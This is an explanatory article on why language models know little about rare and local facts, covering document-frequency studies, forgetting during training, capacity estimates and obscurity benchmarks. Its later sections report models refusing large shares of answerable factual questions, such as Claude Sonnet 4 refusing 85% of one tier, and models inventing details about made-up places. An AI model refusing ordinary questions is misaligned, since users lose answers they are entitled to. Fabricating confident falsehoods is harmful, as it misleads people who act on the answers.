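# Long-tail, local and geographically uneven knowledge in language models

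## What long-tail and local knowledge mean

Long-tail knowledge consists of facts that appear rarely in written sources. Local knowledge consists of facts about a particular small place, its people, institutions and habits, whether or not anyone has written them down. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, so they learn most about what people write about most. The name of the president of France appears in a huge number of the documents a model learns from, but the name of the clerk of a sparsely populated American county may appear only on one page of the county's website and in a few notices in a local newspaper, or not at all.

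The gap matters to arguments about AI and power because much power depends on people and sites that few people write about. In parts of the United States, for example, a county clerk runs elections and keeps the public records, but hardly anyone outside the county could name the clerk. People disagree about whether an AI system would need to know about such people in advance.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

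A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. The model learns facts through these adjustments, rather than by having someone enter them one by one. If thousands of documents continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris", thousands of small adjustments make that completion more likely, and the model comes to produce it reliably.

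In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact's expected effect on a model's weights is proportional to how often it appears in the training text, and that later training on more common material can overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. They add that training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. For an obscure subject, a generic continuation can receive a smaller penalty than the correct but improbable one. Their example is a model that describes a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant because most such people were. This helps explain why wrong answers about obscure subjects tend to look plausible.

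A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. Researchers measure it with a closed-book test, in which the model may not consult any document. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, for example, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed each model four sample questions with their answers, then the test question, and no background text. With retrieval, a separate system finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) searched Wikipedia for the single best-matching paragraph and placed it in front of the question. With a search agent, the model runs its own searches, opens pages and decides what to look for next.

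A closed-book score reflects what the model learned in training. A retrieval score also depends on whether a suitable document exists, whether the search finds it, and whether the model reads it correctly. For example, a model that didn't learn a county clerk's name in training may still find it with a single search.

Even when a model fails a closed-book question, it may have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counts a fact as recalled only if the model correctly answers plain questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band).

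### The skewed distribution of mentions

People write far more about famous things than obscure ones. Under Zipf's law, a common simplification, the number of mentions is proportional to 1/rank. Suppose a body of text mentions a million entities (people, places, organisations and so on) and the most-mentioned one appears 1,000,000 times. The second then appears 500,000 times, the entity at rank 1,000 appears 1,000 times, and the entity at rank 100,000 appears 10 times. The 900,000 entities below that rank, 90% of the total, have fewer than 10 mentions each.

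The sum of 1/rank over the first million ranks is about 14.4, so the text holds about 14.4 million mentions in all. The sum for those 900,000 entities, from rank 100,001 to rank 1,000,000, is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), which gives them about 2.3 million mentions. The bottom 90% of entities therefore share about 16% of all mentions, while the top ten alone have about 20%.

Real text follows the formula only roughly, but the distribution has the same general shape. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) took random entities from a public database and counted their names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text. The counts showed a long tail for all five entity types in the study, including people and locations.

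Many researchers divide the curve into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. In the worked example, the head would hold fewer than 70 entities and the tail more than 990,000. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to the film database IMDb, using viewers' votes to measure popularity. The head had 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million, or more than 99.9% of the total. The tail's share depends partly on what is counted, and it fell to 83% when the paper ranked general encyclopedia entries by the number of facts recorded about each.

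The skew also means that two fair tests of the same model can give very different results. In the example, a tester who picks entities at random will take nine in ten from the group with fewer than 10 mentions. A tester who picks sentences at random will get an entity from that group about one time in six. Question sets that began as quizzes are closer to the second kind of test. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, often asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 supporting documents in the training text.

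### Measures of rarity and what they miss

The most direct measure is the relevant document count, the number of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question asking which city the poet Dante came from, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counting documents that mention the subject, or those that mention the answer, is much less informative. When the subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, these separate counts no longer tracked accuracy.

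The count is still imperfect, because a document can name Dante and Florence without saying that he came from there. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and about 40% were no help. The method also requires the training text, which most companies do not release. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero usually meant that their matching software had failed. This also removed questions about facts that were truly absent from the training text.

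Wikipedia page views are the usual substitute for counting mentions because they are easier to get. But they measure what people read rather than what people write, and the two are only weakly related for rarely mentioned entities, which matter most here. Mozafari and colleagues ranked the 200 least-mentioned and the 200 most-mentioned entities of each type by mentions and by page views, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.76 across both groups together, but 0.10 within the least-mentioned group and practically zero for people and places in that group.

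Some of that drop is statistical. Combining the two extremes and leaving out the middle raises the overall correlation, and any correlation weakens within a narrow range, as it did among the most-mentioned entities, where it was 0.41. Still, page views seem good enough to tell famous entities from obscure ones, but close to useless for ranking the obscure ones.

Page views also differ by language. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found that English and Chinese page views correlate at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An entity without a page has no views at all, and of the 426,449 rivers listed in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, fewer than one in ten have an English Wikipedia page. Braslavski and colleagues then dropped very short pages because they needed enough text to check answers against, and they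 acknowledge that this tilted the set towards better-known rivers. Shared names can also cause errors. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a careless count can attribute one river's popularity to another.

The third common measure is the number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) defines a statement as a combination of a subject, a property and an object, such as the painter Diego Velázquez, date of birth, and the date. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, used statement counts to sort the subjects of their benchmark by popularity. Of these subjects, 62% had fewer than 20 statements and only 5% had 50 or more. But a subject needed 10 statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters to be included, so even the least popular subjects are far better documented than most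 county officials.

A raw count also treats a bare entry and a careful one alike if they have the same number of statements. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) scored entries on six qualities, including how specific the statements are, whether they cite sources, and how many other entries link to them. When they grouped writers by these scores, 80% of Nigerian men and 66% of Nigerian women fell into the thinnest category, compared with about a third of British writers. Only 1% of the Nigerians reached the richest category, compared with 24% of British men and 15% of British women. The scores don't show whether volunteer editors have neglected Nigerian writers, there are few published sources to cite, or the database's categories fit them badly. The difference matters because more editing would fix neglect but not a shortage of sources.

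### Refusals and false answers

A model that lacks a fact can refuse, by saying it does not know or declining to reply, or it can hallucinate, by giving a confident answer that is false or names something that does not exist. The difference matters to anyone who plans to act on the answer, but many tests do not measure it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, whose grading gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading helps hallucination persist, because developers tune models to do well on tests and guessing raises the score.

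If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual reliability across fields, instead calculates the score as 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, with refusals worth zero. A guess that is right with probability *p* then adds 2*p* − 1 on average to the number correct minus the number incorrect, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

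In 2023, Sun and colleagues published results, for models now long superseded, that show how much the choice of rule can matter. They invited each model to reply "unsure" and recorded correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | False | Refused | Correct among attempted | Correct minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
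| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% | 61% | +11.2 |
| ChatGPT | 20.3% | 14.1% | 65.6% | 59% | +6.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 18.2% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 19% | −61.8 |
| Llama 2-70B | 11.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 26% | −22.2 |

ChatGPT and LLaMA-33B gave similar shares of correct answers, but ChatGPT refused to answer about two-thirds of the questions, while LLaMA-33B answered almost all of them and was usually wrong. LLaMA-33B does better than Llama 2-70B in the first column and much worse in the last.

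The same problem affects comparisons between famous and obscure subjects. Among the questions from Sun and colleagues that GPT-4 attempted, the share it answered falsely rose from 37% for head entities to 46% for tail entities. As a share of all questions, false answers fell from 23% to 16%, because GPT-4 refused far more of the tail questions.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation, as Calderon and colleagues do, is harmless when they are rare, and in that study fewer than 5% of responses fell outside the grading. It would be misleading for questions about people. Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of 2026, for everything it knew about each of 100 people with Wikipedia articles. It returned nothing for 32 of them, compared with at most 16 blanks for any other kind of subject. They suspect deliberate abstention, perhaps a by-product of safety training, more than missing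 knowledge. If they are right, counting the blanks as ignorance would understate the knowledge stored in the model, but leaving them out would overstate how much of it a user can get.

Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 things, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", and asked models about them. The only correct response was a blank. GPT-5.4 supplied details for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

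### Rare, local and unwritten facts

The literature has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. Badhe and colleagues use the term broadly to cover rare entities, minority languages, poorly digitised history, specialist fields and tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and seldom put into words. This broad definition suits a survey, but it combines three properties that need to be treated separately when judging what a model could know about a place.

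A fact can be rare without being local, or local without being rare. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 which university gave a certain pattern recognition researcher his doctorate, and it answered Surrey, while the recorded answer was Cambridge. Few documents state this fact, but it is part of an international academic record. The 1958 earthquake and giant wave at Lituya Bay, a remote inlet in Alaska, were local events, but enough people read about them that Braslavski and colleagues placed them in the head of their disaster list. Some facts, such as the name of a county clerk, are usually both rare and local.

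Researchers can use public text to test either kind of fact, because the text contains the correct answers. They can count the documents that mention a fact, ask a model the question and check its reply.

Other facts about a place have never been written down, such as which deputy in the clerk's office really decides what gets done first, whose phone call the sheriff returns, and which objection at a public meeting everyone understands to be a formality. A benchmark built from documents contains no questions about these facts, so its score doesn't show whether a model knows them. Giordano and Razniewski say that their evaluation doesn't cover knowledge absent from their reference documents. Those documents also omit some of what has been written. For a sample of 100 subjects, the 20 web documents they allowed for each contained on average 41% of the information in a collection of 200.

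Unpublished paper files exist as text, but a test drawn from the public web misses them, just as it misses the deputy's unwritten habits. To test a model on either, a researcher would need people in the courthouse to supply the answers, and those people might disagree with one another or have reasons not to share what they know.

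## How recall depends on how often a fact was written down

A model's accuracy on a question rises steeply with the number of training documents that support the answer. Experiments on the training process help explain why models retain so little from a few mentions.

### Counting the documents behind each question

Kandpal and colleagues made their counts in 2.1 terabytes of training text. Their software picked out the names of people, places and things in every document and matched each name to an entry in a public database, which is called entity linking. For each entity, the software stored a list of the documents that mention it. The job took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

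The researchers then ran the same software on two standard question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they took one entity from the accepted answers, found the entity in the question that appeared alongside it most often, and counted the documents that mentioned both. Only about 60% of these documents contained anything useful, so the counts overstate how much support a fact had. Random errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have produced the pattern that follows.

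The researchers tested two families of models whose training documents they had counted: GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion weights, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Its accuracy rose by an average of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Smaller models did worse but showed the same trend. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

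Trivia questions contain clues that help a model guess, and BLOOM also learned from text in other languages, which the researchers did not count. The 25% figure therefore doesn't mean that ten documents are enough to teach a quarter of all facts.

### Is rarity itself the cause?

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on Natural Questions, using questions that five people had answered and grading each person against the other four. Accuracy didn't fall as the facts became rarer, and was highest for the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But these people could see the background text, so they were reading the answers rather than recalling them. The comparison therefore shows that the rare questions are clear and answerable, but not whether people remember rare facts better than models do.

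A stronger test is to change the training text and measure the effect. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They then sorted TriviaQA questions into bands by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), drew 100 questions from each band, and deleted every document relevant to those questions. This removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on the remaining text and compared the two models on the sampled questions.

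The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had supplied the answers. But it also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, and comparing the models only on the affected questions doesn't correct for this. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

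The experiment shows very little about rare facts. Both models did poorly on questions with few relevant documents, so deleting those documents could barely lower accuracy. The result supports the claim that having many relevant documents produces recall, but it can't show how much a third or tenth mention of an obscure fact, such as one about a county clerk, contributes.

### Tests that rank subjects by popularity

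Other researchers rank subjects by popularity instead of counting documents. *Head-to-Tail*, a 2023 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, was an early test of this kind, with 18,171 questions and 16 models. It drew subjects from films, books, academic publishing and a general encyclopedia, and divided those from each source into head, torso and tail, from most to least popular. The researchers wrote 423 question templates, such as one asking where a given scholar took a doctorate. They used each template equally often for all three groups, which partly deals with the worry about difficulty.

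GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave these shares of correct answers:

| Source of questions | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% |
| Academic publishing | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| General encyclopedia | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% |
| All | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |

The decline varies considerably in size and shape. For films, nearly all of it occurs between torso and tail, while for books there is none between head and torso. GPT-4 did better on obscure encyclopedia subjects than on the most prominent academic authors. "Head" means popular within one source, and few people outside a field write about even its best-known scholars.

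The popularity of the subject mattered more than the popularity of the type of fact. When Sun and colleagues regrouped the encyclopedia questions by how common the relation was (birthplace is common, sister college is rare), they found no consistent pattern. GPT-4 did somewhat better on the common relations and ChatGPT somewhat worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that models understand the names of rare relations well enough, and that recorded facts of rarer types are often about famous subjects.

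*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same dependence on frequency across languages. It compared recall with frequency at six points during OLMo's training. The probability of a correct answer rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of how often the fact appeared. The model could recall many of the frequent facts early in training.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of published works to subjects with fewer than 50. Software looked up each reference and scored its title, authors, year and other details. In the 16 models they analysed most closely, a straight-line fit shows that scores rose by about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic. Some of that gain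 may arise because a model can name the ten most famous works in a large field, whereas a tiny subject may have no famous works.

### Why more text and larger models help slowly

Training on five times as many documents about a fact would add about seven points, at about ten points per tenfold increase. Kandpal and colleagues expect only small gains from enlarging datasets by such factors, and they also doubt that more varied text would help much. They ranked the TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents appeared in each of five collections that different groups had assembled separately. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

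This is good evidence that another general scrape of the web would not add much, but it is weaker evidence about local records. High correlations across a wide range of counts can hide disagreement among the rarest items, as happened with page views, and none of the five collections was built to cover local newspapers or council minutes. One that was might contain many documents about people who rarely appear in the others.

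Larger models are the other remedy. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people or a strong specialised system. They give the size as about a quadrillion (10^15) weights in their introduction, but as more than 10^18 in the section that presents the fit. They don't explain the difference, though they note that the required size changes with the models and questions used. The lower figure is about 5,700 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

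Neither number is much use as a forecast. The largest model in the fit is only about 300 times the size of the smallest, so the line extends far beyond the data, and the forecast would hold only if nothing changed except size. The target is also hard for a closed-book model to reach, because the people could read the background text and the specialised system retrieved documents. The fit does show that, for models built like BLOOM, each doubling in size brought only a small and steady gain on rare facts.

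### Forgetting between one mention and the next

Repetition matters partly because models forget. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this forgetting in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. They then resumed training partly trained OLMo models on their original text, with the passages added. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in new wording each time. The researchers repeatedly measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of a test sentence.

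Each appearance raised that probability within a few steps, and it sank again as the model went on to other text. When a passage came back before the earlier gain had disappeared, the gains built up. If *R* is the share of the total gain that remains after the last appearance, then between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ it falls by about

*a* × log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁).

For sentences that the 7-billion-weight model had seen word for word, *a* was between 0.18 and 0.26, so the model lost about a fifth to a quarter of the gain between step 10 and step 100, and the same amount again between step 100 and step 1,000.

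Chang and colleagues extended these lines to estimate when nothing would remain, and got roughly 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens of other text, depending on the stage of training and the type of test. They propose a "learnability threshold", a limit on the gap between mentions beyond which the model never learns a fact, however long training lasts. If the limit were 100 billion tokens and training covered 1.5 trillion, a fact with 100 evenly spaced mentions would appear every 15 billion tokens and its gains would accumulate, but a fact with ten would appear every 150 billion, and the model would lose each gain before the next mention.

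The rise and fall are well documented, but the threshold is a hypothesis. The researchers followed the models for only 1,500 steps after the last insertions, or about 6 billion tokens, so even their lowest estimate is more than ten times beyond the range they observed. They also measured probabilities and didn't check whether the models could write out the answers. BLOOM's accuracy rises gradually with document count, without a sudden jump, although an average over many facts with different thresholds would also rise gradually.

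Any such limit would depend on how developers train the model as well as on how rare the fact is. Training with 128 text sequences per update instead of 2,048 lowered the estimated point of complete loss to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. Exact copies raised the probability more than reworded passages at first, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended at about the same level. A hundred websites that copy one press release add a hundred to the document count, but their early advantage over reworded passages may not last.

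### Competition from better-known facts

Training on other text causes this forgetting because it changes the same weights. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studied the process in small artificial networks that learned 32 tasks at once, some common and some rare. In its analysis, a network with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a feature's task multiplied by the feature's importance to that task.

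For example, suppose one task makes up 99% of the training examples and another makes up 1%, and that in both the importance of successive features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is lower than that of the common task's ninth feature, 0.99 × 1/81, or about 0.012. A network with room for only nine features will therefore learn nine for the common task and none for the rare one. With room for a tenth, it also learns the rare task's first feature.

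The researchers also withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time before bringing it back. Narrow networks learned the task each time it appeared and forgot it before it returned, while wide ones kept most of what they had learned and added to it. Once a wide network has mastered the common tasks, further training on them makes only small corrections, so the network mostly retains the rare one. When Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. These experiments used tasks rather than facts about the world. The results resemble the forgetting of invented facts closely enough to suggest a common cause, but the researchers did not test that.

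If competition for weights is the problem, separating the weights should help. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model that has a large bank of extra weights and fetches only a small part of it for each document. Training on common text then rarely changes the weights that hold a rare fact, while the main model learns what is generally useful.

Facts can also interfere with each other. Smith and colleagues assume that a model stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so recalling one fact picks up noise from the others. In a space of *N* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, or 1% for 10,000 dimensions. A model recalls a fact when the fact's signal, which grows with repetition, is stronger than the noise. The researchers present this as motivation for the curve they fitted, and say their data are consistent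 with the curve but do not rule out others.

A model can get a fact wrong because a similar fact appeared more often in its training data. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of artificial statements. The statements in each pair shared most of their tokens but differed in one detail and in the answer, and one appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then asked about the rarer statement and measured how often the model gave the more common statement's answer. Relative to the model's accuracy on the more common statement, this error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore increased it as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The training data contained no false statements, so bad data could not explain the errors.

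This limits what a document count can predict. A model may still replace a fact that has 1,000 supporting documents with a similar one that has 100,000, and Zhang and colleagues say that even facts that aren't rare can be overshadowed. In an example from *Head-to-Tail* that fits this pattern, GPT-4 was asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. It named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a later and much better-known novel of that title, instead of Stuart Woods. A model could easily make the same mistake when asked about the sheriff of one of the many American counties called Washington.

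A model that has learned a rare fact can still fail to produce it. Badhe and colleagues point out that standard methods for choosing the next token discard the least likely candidates first, and these may include a correct but unusual name.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less prone to overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing worsened with size in models of 160 million to 13 billion weights, and they suggest that larger models compress similar statements together more readily. But the larger BLOOM models did better on real questions about rare facts. Both results could be true, because the artificial statements measure only one type of error. A larger model might answer more questions about rare facts correctly overall but be more likely to give the famous answer when two subjects are easily confused.

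## How much rare knowledge larger models have added

Larger models can store more facts, and researchers have tried to measure this capacity in bits. One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

### The limit on storage

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial collections of simple facts, each made of a subject, a property and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (weight). At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

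Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data instead, because it contains no patterns that would let a model predict one part from another. They trained models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on increasingly large datasets until the amount memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on its own networks and got 0.78 bits per parameter. The smallest of those networks held only about 4,900 bits, and the paper presents its maxima as amounts achieved rather than upper limits. The figure evidently depends on the setup, and nobody has measured it this way in a model of commercial size.

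At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can hold 2 trillion bits. Suppose a fact about a person takes 50 bits, with 33 to identify one of 8 billion people and 17 to identify one of about 131,000 possible values, such as a town or an employer. The model could then hold 40 billion facts, or about five per living person. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could hold nine per person, and at 0.78 about two.

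Storage alone doesn't prevent a large model from knowing a great deal about local officials such as county clerks. Five facts about every person would fill the whole model, but it doesn't have to store the same amount about everyone. If it kept facts only about the one person in a thousand who holds some local office, it would have room for 5,000 facts about each.

### Why rare facts don't fill the space

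The capacity figures are upper limits, because they come from models trained repeatedly on the same material. Allen-Zhu and Li list training duration as one factor in how much a model stores. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the facts. A clerk's name that appears on one county web page is repeated far less than that, and Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model loses much of what it gains from a single mention as it trains on other text. The weights also have to hold grammar and general skills, which the artificial datasets hardly require.

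Real models fall far short of the theoretical limit. Mistral 7B has about as many parameters as the model that could in theory hold all of English Wikipedia. In a test from Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), it correctly answered 45% of the questions in a group that included the year of the Camp David Accords, and 19% in a harder group that included the year the journal *Cancer* first appeared.

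### A test with seven tiers of obscurity

Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, built this test after three years of asking new models about Hackergame, his university's annual computer-security contest, whose challenges have odd Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but produced false titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from several years in a row.

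The test has 1,400 questions. To test only facts that a model has stored, Li removed questions that it could answer with a rule or some arithmetic. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of what it proposed was easy, however obscure the questions Li asked for. Most of the harder questions therefore come from databases: 557 from Wikidata, mainly about institutions, landmarks and places, and 345 about individual computer scientists. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten.

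Each question's difficulty tier depends on which of six reference models, ordered from very small to very large, is the first to answer it correctly. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one did not, which he took as a sign of ambiguity.

| Tier | First reference model to answer | Parameters | Example |
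|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | Year Hunan Normal University opened |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | Year Lawrence Heritage State Park opened |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Year of the founding of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Year the Museu da Misericórdia opened |
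| 7 | None | – | Country where Tadekho Hill stands |

A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. Refusals and wrong answers count as zero. In the current version, from July 2026, Li left out 89 questions that had faulty answers or names shared by several people or places.

### What each increase in size adds

Li ran the test on 93 open models, whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A straight line fits the results well (R² = 0.91):

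score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(*N*),

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions and the score is a percentage. The line gives about 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Each doubling adds just under five points.

The slope of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size depends largely on how Li built the test. If every reference model answered exactly the questions in its own tier and the easier ones, the smallest would score one-seventh, or 14%, and Kimi K2.5 would score five-sevenths, or 71%. The design alone would then produce a rise of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase. The slope is therefore not a natural rate at which models gain facts. The fit does show, however, that dozens of other models, from 19 developers in all, fall close to the same line. Scores on SimpleQA, an independent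 test of short factual questions, are nearly as closely related to size (R² = 0.90), although only ten of the open models had published scores.

The average also hides large differences between tiers. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 30 points on tier 4 and 22 on tier 5, but only 8 on tier 6 and 2 on tier 7. Li describes each tier as following an S-shaped curve that is flat until models reach a certain size, then steep, then flat again near the top. If so, most open models are still too small to have reached the steep part of the tier 6 curve.

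Many recent large models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' scores better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), as one would expect if the facts are spread across all the groups. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) is a replication posted on the forum LessWrong. Sturb and LawrenceC think the contrast is partly an artefact, because the number used per token varies little from model to model. When they instead compared errors in predicting size, the error was only about 13% larger for the number used per token than for the total.

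### The rarest facts

The companies behind the strongest models don't disclose their sizes, but Li could still give those models the questions.

| Model | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11% | 13% | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72% | 32% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 67% | 26% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 80% | 44% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% |
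| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 41% | 13% | 5% |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models went from answering about a quarter of the tier 6 questions correctly to answering two-thirds (67.4%). Guessing can't explain this large gain, since a tiny model scored only 8% on the same questions. But tier 6 consists, by definition, of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and the smaller reference models did not, so it isn't a random sample of obscure facts. Google's Gemini 3 models score up to 94% on it for that reason, and Li leaves them out of his comparison of leading models. GPT-5.5 answered about two-thirds of the questions that one rival model answered correctly at that level, and its score on all similarly obscure facts could be much lower.

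Tier 7 scores are much harder to interpret. The best models reach about 22% to 28%, but SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters and can't reliably name the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, scored 18%. Some answers are easy to guess, such as the country of a mountain, and a correct guess at a computer scientist's field earns half a point. Gemini 3 Flash with extra reasoning switched on had the highest score, 28%, but it answered almost every tier 7 question and got 68% of them wrong. Li put questions in tier 7 because Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other reference models had missed them, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11%. Li acknowledges the guessing and says that nine of the questions are too easy for the tier. A difference of a few points between two models on this tier is poor evidence that one knows more than the other.

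Whether models can answer a question also depends on the kind of fact it asks for. For the Wikidata questions, Li used the number of Wikipedia language editions covering each subject to predict how many models would answer. Models answered questions about when a journal began about 20 percentage points more often than predicted, and questions about when a town or other place began 31 points less often. Li suggests that bibliographies constantly repeat a journal's details, while a town's founding date usually appears in one paragraph of its Wikipedia article and is left out of other writing about the town. Li had only 40 journal and 44 place questions, and didn't measure how often the training text states each fact. Still, the explanation fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that documents help models answer a question only when they mention both the subject and the answer. It would apply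 at least as strongly to the names of a town's officials, which Li did not test.

Prominence helps models recall some facts about a subject far more than others. For subjects with 16 or more language editions, models supplied the name 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time, compared with 30% and 26% for subjects with five or fewer. Nearly all of the thousands of mentions of a well-known bridge include its name, but few include the date it opened.

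### Cautious models and confident guessers

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% overall, below the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.5% and about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several years older. Li attributes the drop to caution, since later Opus models refuse to answer far more often and a refusal gets no credit even when the model could have produced the answer.

The same thing seems to have happened when the score fell from 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. On tier 5, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. It would be surprising if training the newer model had erased that much knowledge, but the scores can't rule it out. Li acknowledges this and treats the results for cautious models as lower bounds.

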